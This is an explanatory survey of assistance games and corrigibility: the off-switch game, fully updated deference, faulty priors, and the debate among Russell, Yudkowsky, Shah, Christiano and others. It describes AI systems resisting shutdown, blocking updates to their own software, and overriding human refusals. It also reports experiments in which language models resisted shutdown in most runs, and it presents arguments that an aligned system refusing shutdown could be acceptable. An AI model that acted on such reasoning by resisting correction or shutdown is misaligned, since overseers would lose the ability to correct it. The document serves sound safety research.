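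How quickly the system can learn this much depends on who picks the tasks. If the system picks them, it can run a binary search. In each task, the person can either stay in a state or move to a reference state with reward 0, and the system adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. The person's choice shows whether the state's own reward is above or below a threshold, which halves the range of possible values. A single demonstration does this for all the states. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations locate each one to within 0.001.

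That is fast, but few people would let a robot choose their tasks as experiments. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even the least favourable. The system proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the system has made a mistake, meaning that its proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The system keeps a region of possible rewards shaped like a stretched ball and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake lets it cut the region through the centre and discard one side. With d unknown numbers in the reward, it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and no method can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε).

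For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound in the proof is about 1,065 mistakes. This is for the worst possible sequence of tasks, so an ordinary household should have far fewer. But the system learns only from its mistakes. It acts on one estimate at a time and never asks first, so it might spoil several dinners before it learns where the tomatoes go.

A system can also make few mistakes without having found the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the system can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, while learning nothing more about what the person wants. The copy is all that household needs. But if the system identified the reward, the person could stop supervising it even when the tasks changed, which is an advantage of finding the right hypothesis over the right region.

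### How many cells a person can signal

So far the robot could ask for whatever division it wanted. In many tasks, though, the person can give only a few different signals before the robot has to act. With k signals, the person can split Θ into at most k cells, and the robot can respond with at most k different actions. Two signals are enough for the tomatoes. In the blending task, a third signal lets the person distinguish smooth soup, chunky soup and salad, but a fourth would add nothing.

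Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse the repeated version of this problem. In each of T rounds, the person has a preference θ, which can change between rounds, and takes one action. The assistant sees the action, responds, and learns what reward the two of them received. Their measure of success, *assistance regret*, is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward actually received)

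When α is 1, this compares the pair's performance with the best they could have achieved using one fixed code throughout. A smaller α lowers the standard.

With 20 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10³⁰ pairs of policies, too many to try them all. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the problem manageable by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each human action. The person, who knows θ, chooses the entry with the highest reward. Adding an entry never lowers the reward, but it helps less when the menu is already long, because it matters only for preferences that the existing entries serve less well. Functions with these diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and efficient methods can maximize them approximately. Applied to menus with one response per human action, these methods guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%,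 of the best possible value.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless two complexity classes, RP and NP, are equal, which most researchers think is very unlikely. The proof uses games in which the person's action is only a signal, and each response is worth 1 for some preferences, called its decision region, and 0 for the rest. With k signals, the pair has to choose k regions that together contain as many of the preferences as possible. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a fraction better than 1 − 1/e for it is NP-hard.

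A small example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose there are six equally likely dishes and two signals, so the menu can include only two ways of preparing the vegetables. One preparation suits dishes 2 to 5, a second suits 1 to 3, and a third suits 4 to 6. Starting with the preparation that suits the most dishes leaves room for only one more, so the menu covers at most five dishes, while the other two preparations together cover all six. With so few options, a computer can check every combination. The hardness result concerns large problems in the worst case.

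In the repeated game, the two players also have to arrive at matching policies without anyone choosing for both of them. In the solution by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human's algorithm changes its policy rarely and the assistant's adapts quickly. With α at 1 − 1/e, regret is the players' total shortfall from 63% of the best pair's reward, though they may do better than that in practice. Regret grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new policies, regret grows roughly as the square root of T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

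The guarantee requires the human to follow a particular algorithm, which real people won't do. It also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and an opponent who knows how both players choose can pick each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds. The players choose independently, so the opponent can always find a preference that they will convey correctly at most half the time. In hindsight, some fixed code would have worked in at least two thirds of the rounds, so the pair scores at least a sixth of a point per round less than that code, however long they play. People's preferences can also change in response to what an assistant does, even though no opponent chooses them, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

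## Why an uncertain assistant lets itself be corrected, and when it does not

A person who stops a robot also gives it information. If the robot is about to tip the last tomatoes into the pot and the person says no, that is strong evidence that the person wants salad. A robot that maximizes the person's reward can therefore have much the same reason to let people stop it as it has to ask about dinner.

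### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff.

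| Robot's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U is, this number is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least as high as the average value of either alternative:

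E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting beats acting at once by the average harm the human prevents, and it beats switching off by the average benefit the human allows. If the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem.

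In an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, an assistant could book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, the user approves with probability 0.6, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Neth adds a more confident assistant, which considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely. For this assistant, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. It should still ask, but it gains only 0.5 by asking, compared with 8 in Russell's example.

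The robot gains by waiting only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning might switch the robot off, waiting gives a random mixture of U and 0, which on average can't exceed the better of the two. The gain also requires uncertainty, because a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a rational human and loses by waiting for one who might make a mistake.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible.

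### What the theorem assumes

The human must know what is best for them and choose it, and the robot must receive that choice correctly and without any loss of utility. The robot must maximize expected utility, update by Bayes' rule and have a sound model of what the human might value. It must not know anything relevant that the human doesn't. The human's decision must be its only source of information about U, and the next section covers what happens when it isn't.

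Other versions of the theorem have similar conditions. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt prove that an assistance-game agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. They assume, among other things, that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent has access to the human's observations.

### Mistaken and misleading answers

People make mistakes, so a robot should sometimes ignore their corrections. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. The car has correct information about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't judge whether something was wrong, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

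With adults the case is less clear. Neth supposes that the user in the second hotel example gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. If the assistant has to follow the answer, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so asking is worse once ε exceeds 0.5 ÷ 41, or about 1.2%. In Russell's original example, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 31%. In general, when acting looks good on average, the threshold is the average harm that a perfect human would prevent, divided by the sum of that harm and the average benefit they would allow. A confident robot expects to do little harm, so even a low rate of human error can make asking worse than acting.

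It also matters which decisions people get wrong. Neth's error rate is the same for a wonderful hotel and a barely acceptable one. In the Boltzmann model, most errors occur when little is at stake. If the user's errors follow that model, the second assistant should keep asking until about 8% of the answers are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of trade-off, for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

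gain from waiting = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how fast the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a human who responds to what is at stake, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the average loss corrections would cause if they were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

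A defender could say that a robot with an accurate prior is right to ignore an unreliable answer. Neth accepts this, but replies that the off-switch game was supposed to remove the need to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably just as hard. Deferring most of the time may also not be enough, because a single mistake could be irreversible. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange permanently. A robot that was confident in the plan and doubted human answers might carry it out without asking.

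Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives a reason to expect more deference when the stakes are that high. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, especially if people can express how worried they are. Suppose a plan is worth 40 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 otherwise. Acting without asking has an expected value of about 30, but asking first is better as long as fewer than about 20% of the answers are wrong. So even a small probability of catastrophe makes a robot much more tolerant of human error, if it considers the catastrophe possible and recognizes it as bad.

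Thorstad also discusses tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which language models worked through maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by explaining the reason for the shutdown. None of these models was built to solve an assistance game, so the tests provide little evidence about the theorem, but they do suggest that models are more likely to comply with a clear request that includes a reason.

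### Hearing a refusal without obeying it

Neth points out that learning what someone wants is different from deferring to them. Suppose the user gives the confident hotel assistant the wrong answer 2% of the time. If the assistant must obey a refusal, asking is worth 39.68, less than the 40 it expects from booking without asking, so it doesn't ask. If it can ask and then do as it likes, asking is also worth 40, because it will book whatever the user says. Even after a "no", booking has an expected value of about 2.8, since the refusal may be a mistake. Good's theorem still holds here, but the user can't stop the booking.

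*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a series of orders. One obeys every order. The other uses the orders to infer what the human wants, then takes the action that looks best. With a correct model, the optimal inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. As the inferring robot learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn.

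This result suits someone who wants the best dinner, but not someone who needs the robot to stop when told. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now because the robots' models are likely to be wrong.

They also found that a cruder method of inference can be safer. A robot that acts on the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the reward that makes the orders so far most probable, behaves the same way even if it misjudges how reliable the human is (β). In their model, a wrong β only rescales the estimated reward, which doesn't change the best action. The theoretically best robot also uses a prior, and β determines how much weight the orders get against that prior, so a wrong β can change what the robot does.

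### Systems with a reason not to listen

Neth's doubts about Good's theorem, described in the previous section, matter here because a system that avoids information may have no reason to defer. A system that follows the cautious decision rules discussed there sometimes avoids evidence because it could be misleading, and some rules that use a range of probabilities instead of a single number can have the same effect. One reply is that designers shouldn't build such systems, but Neth answers that many people are cautious in these ways and may want assistants that share their caution.

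Neth also argues that a machine can reasonably doubt its own updating, both because exact updating takes too much computation and because a machine is a physical object that can malfunction. An advanced machine would probably take this possibility into account.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, address the point about computation by simulating 1,000 robots that each learned from 30 noisy choices by a human. Robots with a full posterior sometimes deferred, while those that kept only a single best estimate never did. Three ways of computing the posterior, two of them approximate, led to similar decisions, which suggests that approximate updating is good enough in simple cases. The experiment doesn't address the worry about a system that expects its updating to fail, and Benavoli and colleagues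 accept that this is still an open problem.

### When the robot's own model is wrong

A robot that infers what the human wants becomes too disobedient when its model leaves out something the human cares about, as in the simulation from Hadfield-Menell's thesis described earlier. Milli and colleagues propose a test to detect such omissions. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. A maximum likelihood robot should almost always find that it would have, because some reward in its hypothesis space will usually make a given order the best action. If it often finds that it would not have obeyed, its hypothesis space probably lacks something, and it should go on obeying. In simulations, robots with this test did better when features were missing and just as well when none were.

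*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a simple programming error can defeat both the theorem and this test. A robot can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, the robot has a sign error in its code and values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54 from the risky plan, so it prefers that plan under both hypotheses about θ. In the terms of the previous section, the two hypotheses are in the same decision region. An order can only change their probabilities, so the robot prefers the risky plan whatever the human says.

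In 5% of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, which leads to a loss of 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and the human can't recover that in the other 95% of cases because no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates an expected value of 2 or 54 for not shutting down and 0 for shutting down, so it doesn't shut down.

The theorems assume that the robot's probabilities and reward formula are correct, so they don't apply when either is wrong. Milli and colleagues' test can miss such errors. For example, Carey describes a robot that confuses a good action with a bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, because it gives both actions the same label, but it always carries out the bad one.

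Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders solves Carey's first problem. The human can order the safe plan and then shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the shutdown order works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes healthy robots shut down as well. Carey also tries compensating the robot for whatever it would lose by shutting down. This works if the robot loses something by avoiding the button, but fails if it gains even slightly.

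Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove or bypass it, and considers this feasible within an assistance game. This approach would require much less of the system to be correct than the theorem does.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The human knows U in the original game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers cases where each side has only part of the information. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

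| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is rational and shares its goal.

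If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer in optimal play if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can communicate all of it. Partial improvements can make the assistant defer less. In a variation on the example, the best assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but asks about only one of the two kinds of code when the person knows the full number. In some games, adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

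Garber and colleagues argue that this can be a concern even though the best pair of policies, by definition, gives the human the highest payoff. A payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, in which case the person might prefer control to a higher score. They don't know how often this happens in practice. The condition for safe deference is hard to meet when a system has far more information than it can explain.

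### Incomplete preferences and a separate priority for shutdown

Benavoli and colleagues trace some apparent human irrationality to the way developers collect preferences. Suppose a person who cares about both price and comfort has to choose between a cheap hotel and a comfortable one. If neither seems better overall, they may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes a single utility function would treat this as random error. If it were also certain of its estimate, it would have no reason to defer to the person, even though the person is rational.

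They fix this by letting people say that they can't compare two options, and by having the robot learn several utility functions, such as one for price and one for comfort. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never *dominated*, which means roughly that no other choice is clearly better once all the utilities are considered. This is weaker than proving that deferring is best. If the human also makes genuine mistakes, whether an uncertain robot should defer still depends on the case.

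Benavoli and colleagues add a separate rule for shutdown. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 20 for obeying a shutdown command, and each dinner it cooks is worth 10. The bonus is enough if ignoring the command would let the robot cook one more dinner, but not if it would let it cook three more. Enough dinners would outweigh any finite bonus, and an infinite bonus would make it impossible to compare one obedient plan with another. The rule is therefore a *lexicographic* ranking, which compares plans first by whether they obey the command and considers dinners only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues call such preferences "non-Archimedean" because no amount of the lower-ranked good can make up for a loss of the higher-ranked one.

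This priority doesn't follow from uncertainty about what the person wants, so designers would have to build it in, as with Carey's module. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to do this. They also warn that strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown command easier to handle because its meaning is clear, provided that the system can stop safely, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a robot might be able to make its obedience slightly more reliable by checking its off switch again, and a strict ranking would put that check ahead of any amount of cooking.

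## What happens when the assistant has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can find out whether its plan is good only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable its off switch, gather that information, and then choose between acting and shutting down. The robot's deference therefore depends on its other sources of information as well as its uncertainty, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) also points out.

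The general form of this objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets it out. Once a system has learned all it can about its goal, uncertainty gives it no reason to defer. A system that expects to reach this point may have no reason to defer now.

### Shutdown, compromise or more learning

Suppose a robot gardener thinks its owner wants vegetables, flowers or a lawn on an empty plot, each with probability one third. It starts digging vegetable beds, then sees the owner walking towards its off switch. It concludes that the owner doesn't want vegetables, so flowers and a lawn now each have probability one half.

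| What the robot does next | If flowers | If lawn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flowers everywhere | 9 | −3 | 3 |
| Lays a lawn everywhere | −3 | 9 | 3 |
| Does half of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Switches off and leaves the plot to the owner | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stays on, finds out which, then does it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without the last row, the robot should switch off. Yudkowsky accepts this part of the argument, which assumes that no single plan can be close to the best under every remaining hypothesis and that the robot believes people left to themselves will do fairly well by the true reward. The owner doesn't have to be as good a gardener as the robot, because any score above 4 beats the compromise.

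When a system considers a wider range of possible goals, compromising between them usually works less well and being switched off becomes more attractive. But some goals are easy to combine. In Yudkowsky's example, a system believes the true goal is either paperclips or staples. Filling the universe with half paperclips and half staples would probably score better, on average, than anything people would do after switching the system off.

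The robot's decision changes in the last row of the table, which also assumes that the robot can learn from the owner while it stays on and can then use the answer better than the owner could. The robot doesn't have to learn perfectly. If it picks the right option with probability q, staying on is worth 9q − 3(1 − q), which is more than 6 whenever q is above 0.75. With perfect learning, the robot would accept a delay that reduced the payoff by up to 3.

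The robot makes this choice while it is still evenly split between flowers and a lawn. It only has to predict that it will learn which one is wanted. Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee that a system will eventually want to run things without interference, a sufficiently capable system can foresee this too and will act accordingly from the start. It would then be no more willing to shut down than a system whose fixed reward already contained the same final conclusions.

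*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a simpler result for POMDPs in which a system gets no reward after switching off. The optimal policy never shuts the system down when continuing has a higher expected value. In Yudkowsky's example, the robot is more likely to shut down because it also counts what the owner does afterwards.

### Why hiding the answer doesn't help

Yudkowsky argues that designers, who might try to make the robot believe it can't learn the true reward by watching people, would undermine its reason for deferring. If the owner would plant flowers under one possible goal and lay a lawn under the other, the robot can learn which goal is right from what the owner does. If the owner would do the same thing under both goals, that plan has to suit both fairly well, or switching off wouldn't be attractive to the robot. The robot could then probably find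 a plan that suits both even better.

The robot could also have uncertainty that no observation of people would reduce. It then has no reason to consult them, and it maximizes the mean reward, as explained in an earlier section.

The forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that a system is cautious because of the information it expects to gain, measured by how far it expects its probabilities to move. The post adds that this expected gain falls towards zero fairly quickly as a Bayesian system follows its own policy. By then, the system needs to have a good idea of the true reward. A reply points out that this idea needn't be exact, since a household robot can do without the ideal cleaning schedule if it cleans fairly regularly.

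### When the true reward is missing

So far, the robot's staying on has also been best for the owner, who gets a garden worth 9 instead of 6. Now suppose the plot has an old oak that the owner would be horrified to lose. Nobody included trees in the robot's hypothesis space, so every reward in Θ depends only on what grows in the beds. The oak shades the beds, so all of the robot's plans begin by felling it. If losing the oak is worth −60 to the owner, the values are as follows.

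| What the robot does | Robot's estimate | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fells the oak and does half of each | 4 | −56 |
| Switches off | 6 | 6 |
| Stays on, learns, fells the oak and plants | 9 | −51 |

The robot's estimates haven't changed, so it still stays on. The owner may shout at it to leave the tree alone, but if every hypothesis in Θ gives those words the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged. The robot might ask whether the owner prefers flowers or a lawn and act on the answer, while the owner's main wish has no effect on what it does.

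Yudkowsky expects real systems to be in this position. He thinks that, for any prior people currently know how to write down, the reward a system would settle on after seeing all the evidence is probably very far from what people value. Carey makes the related point about programming that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter to be reliably corrigible through uncertainty alone.

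The problem returns if the owner tries to install new software that includes trees in Θ. The new version would spare the oak and grow less in its shade, perhaps reaching 5 by the old version's standards. The old version expects 9 if it stays as it is, so it has a reason to block the update, just as the robot with a running estimate had a reason to cover its camera. Putting the unknown reward inside the objective solved this problem for revisions within Θ, but not for revisions of Θ itself. One commenter on the forum essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes this as having only one level of corrigibility, where people can correct the system's beliefs about its objective but not the rules by which it forms them.

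### Refusing to shut down can be right

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher who has defended the use of uncertainty against this objection, first asks whether the system is right that shutdown would be bad. It is right if the true reward is in Θ and its beliefs are sound. In the garden without the oak, a robot that switched off would leave the owner with 6 instead of 9. The disaster with the oak comes from a prior that assigned the owner's real wishes a probability of zero. Vendrov thinks any supporter of the approach would agree that the true reward needs a probability above zero, so he treats the faulty prior as a separate problem.

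In principle, such a prior is easy to describe. It could include every computer program that assigns values to outcomes, with more weight on shorter programs. Vendrov accepts that reasoning with this prior may be hopelessly slow. The system would still need a model of the human.

A system with a good prior could still have false beliefs, which Vendrov considers a more serious worry. Developers may select systems more for getting things done than for accuracy, so a system that takes the time to keep its beliefs accurate could lose out to one that doesn't. More capable systems might not make fewer mistakes either. A critic replied that what a system counts as a mistake depends partly on its prior, so a more capable gardener with no hypotheses about trees would still fell the oak, and would do it more efficiently.

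Rohin Shah reaches a similar conclusion. In a comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, he says that if the problems of specifying the prior and the human model somehow vanished, the resulting system would be "aligned but not corrigible". It would prevent people from shutting it down, and he thinks that would be fine. He gives the example of a toddler who angrily wishes its parents were dead, and points out that obeying this wish would hardly be good for the toddler.

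Nor does it worry Shah that the assistant would eventually behave as if it had a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because someone has to get so much right beforehand, whereas a well-specified assistant would spend a very long time checking before it did anything irreversible. He imagines a superintelligent system with billions of years ahead of it. Such a system should spend a thousand years learning a single bit about the reward if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that this will double the value of the outcome. (A thousand years is a millionth of a billion years.)

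This patience is only useful if the system knows what to check. The robot gardener could study its owner indefinitely without learning about the oak. Shah acknowledges that the safety margins may be narrow for this reason. A slightly wrong model of the human could lead to a slightly wrong reward, and then to catastrophe. He isn't sure it would, since people provide an enormous amount of evidence that they don't want to be killed, and a model would have to be badly wrong to fail to infer this.

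Thorstad doubts the step from imperfect alignment to catastrophe for similar reasons. He compares an AI system to his dog, which likes to eat revolting things but will drop them when asked. He argues that a system would cause an existential catastrophe after people had emphatically told it to stop only if it were badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. Yudkowsky's argument does assume this kind of confusion, which can be quite specific. In the garden example, the robot responds correctly to everything its owner says about flowers but still ignores a warning about a tree.

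### Russell's replies to Yudkowsky

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short written exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Russell objects that Yudkowsky's argument assumes the system is completely certain of a terrible reward, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out every other reward. In Russell's proposal, the system starts with a weak prior and narrows it gradually. As long as it might learn more, it acts cautiously, asks for permission and keeps observing.

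Yudkowsky answers that the system will stop exploring once further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It will then maximize the mean of the rewards it hasn't ruled out. He expects that mean to be far from human values under any rule that anyone can currently state. Since the system can foresee this moment, it will protect itself beforehand.

Russell also applies the off-switch game to the option of staying on. "Do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other, so the system should propose it and let the human decide, unless it already knows what the human will say. Staying on might use scarce resources or block a railway line, but Russell sees nothing wrong with it if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

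In the garden without the oak, this reply seems right. A rational owner who knew that the robot would reach 9 would let it carry on, so the robot would infer from a refusal that staying on was worse than it had thought. But this inference works only if some reward in Θ makes the refusal sensible. When the owner refuses because of the oak, the robot has no hypothesis that explains why. If its model of humans allows for mistakes, it will treat the refusal as a mistake.

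How much the robot learns from a refusal also depends on what else the human could have said. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one harmful and one useful. The robot proposes the harmful action first, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot would obey in a single-round game, but with 99 rounds left it stays on, does nothing that round, and then proposes the other action, because it has learned from the order only that the first action is bad.

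The fix is to let the human say "wait" as well. A human who thinks the robot could still do something useful will then say "wait", so an order to switch off means nothing is worth trying, and the robot has no reason to disobey. In the essay's examples, robots that disobeyed usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with the action the human had rejected. This is reassuring about what a robot does when it disobeys, but less so about what a robot with a faulty hypothesis space does later.

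Russell's other reply is that designers make real progress by telling a system to learn human values instead of writing them down. Critics say that this only replaces one problem with another, because someone still has to get the learning rule right. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which nobody could guess but which an algorithm can compute and be proved to compute correctly. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule would almost certainly be much simpler than a full description of human values. But he says that nobody has such a rule, and that a faulty one gives no protection because the system will resist having it corrected.

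### The part that uncertainty leaves unsolved

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human feedback to train AI systems, agrees that uncertainty does not let designers avoid this. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he sets aside most of the practical difficulties by imagining that designers have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. They would still have to find some reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano considers this problem wide open.

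Even a perfect prediction of someone's behaviour doesn't show which parts of it are mistakes, a difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann formalized. Simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

He considers fully updated deference a good argument against using uncertainty as a substitute for solving this problem. Many researchers want corrigible systems because they don't expect to get value learning right, but in the long run an uncertain system accepts correction only to the extent that its value learning is right. He says one can still be optimistic if that limit is far away or if the other difficulties of value learning prove manageable.

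After talking with Russell, Christiano reported that Russell accepts that the problem may be hard in the limit, but hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI. Each generation of systems would then have a model of human values good enough for its capabilities. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a short-term stopgap, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. In his essay he is less hopeful about the science itself. He thinks researchers might well conclude that the question of what a person really wants wasn't well defined.

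### What the parties actually dispute

The participants disagree less on the central point than it appears from their exchanges. None of them thinks that uncertainty can make up for a prior that excludes everything close to the truth. Yudkowsky, Vendrov and Shah also agree that a system with the right prior and the right model of the human would be good to have, even if it sometimes refused to shut down.

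Russell and Alexander differ on how much damage a nearly correct reward would do. Russell argues that if the learned reward is 0.1% off, people get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. He measures the error by the value lost, so his conclusion is true by definition. Alexander uses the 0.1% to measure how much the learned reward differs from the true one, and that kind of error can have any effect on the outcome. A reward that matched the preferences of the gardener's owner on 999 of 1,000 features would still lead to a loss of 51 if it left out the oak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete rewards gives a general reason to worry about such omissions, though its conditions may not always hold.

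Shah's point about evidence seems persuasive for the most obvious human wishes. Christiano likewise thinks it very unlikely that realistic uncertainty about human wishes would lead an AI system to kill everyone. The harder cases are things people care about but rarely mention or act on, because these leave much less evidence.

The parties also disagree about whether to aim for a system that people can correct even when its value learning has failed. Yudkowsky thinks this is necessary because he doesn't expect the first attempt at value learning to succeed. He would like the system to share its designers' doubt and believe that, even after it has considered all the evidence, its conclusions could be worse than what people would do without it. This is difficult because anything that supports this doubt, such as people trying to switch it off, is also evidence the system can use to update its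 beliefs, and it then trusts its new conclusions.

Yudkowsky compares this to *Death in Damascus*, a decision theory puzzle. A person must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has told them that whichever city they choose will be the wrong one. A corrigible system would similarly need to expect any conclusion it reaches to be wrong, except the decision to shut down. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether any decision theory provides reasoning that designers could adapt for this.

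*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) avoids the problem by changing the goal directly. The off-switch result applies only to a system already trying to maximize a human's utility, and the paper considers getting a system to do that a difficult open problem in itself. Its method can turn any goal into a version under which the system shuts down when someone presses the button and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. An extension deals with whether new agents the system creates will also be corrigible.

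## Wrong models of the human, and humans who can be influenced

Russell and Yudkowsky argued mostly about rewards that are missing from Θ. An assistant can also go wrong when the true reward is in Θ. It may misread the person, the person may not yet know what they want, or the assistant may be able to change what they want. The standard assistance game rules out all three.

### When more evidence makes things worse

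Suppose someone prefers salad to soup, but the soup tins are at the front of the cupboard, so they have soup when they are tired. They choose soup on 60% of evenings. A robot uses a model that leaves out the position of the tins and assumes that people choose the dish they prefer on 80% of evenings. The robot starts with even odds between "prefers soup" and "prefers salad". Each soup evening then multiplies the odds of "prefers soup" by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each salad evening divides them by 4.

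| Evenings watched | Evenings with soup | Odds that the person prefers soup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 to 1 |
| 20 | 12 | 256 to 1 |
| 50 | 30 | About a million to 1 |

The same data would lead a robot with a better model to the right answer. Suppose that, with the tins where they are, someone who prefers soup would choose it on 95% of evenings and someone who prefers salad would choose soup on 60%. After the first ten evenings, a robot with this model would put the odds that the person prefers salad at about 260 to 1. Giving the first robot a better prior would only delay its mistake. Even if it had started at 9 to 1 in favour of salad, it would have favoured soup after ten evenings.

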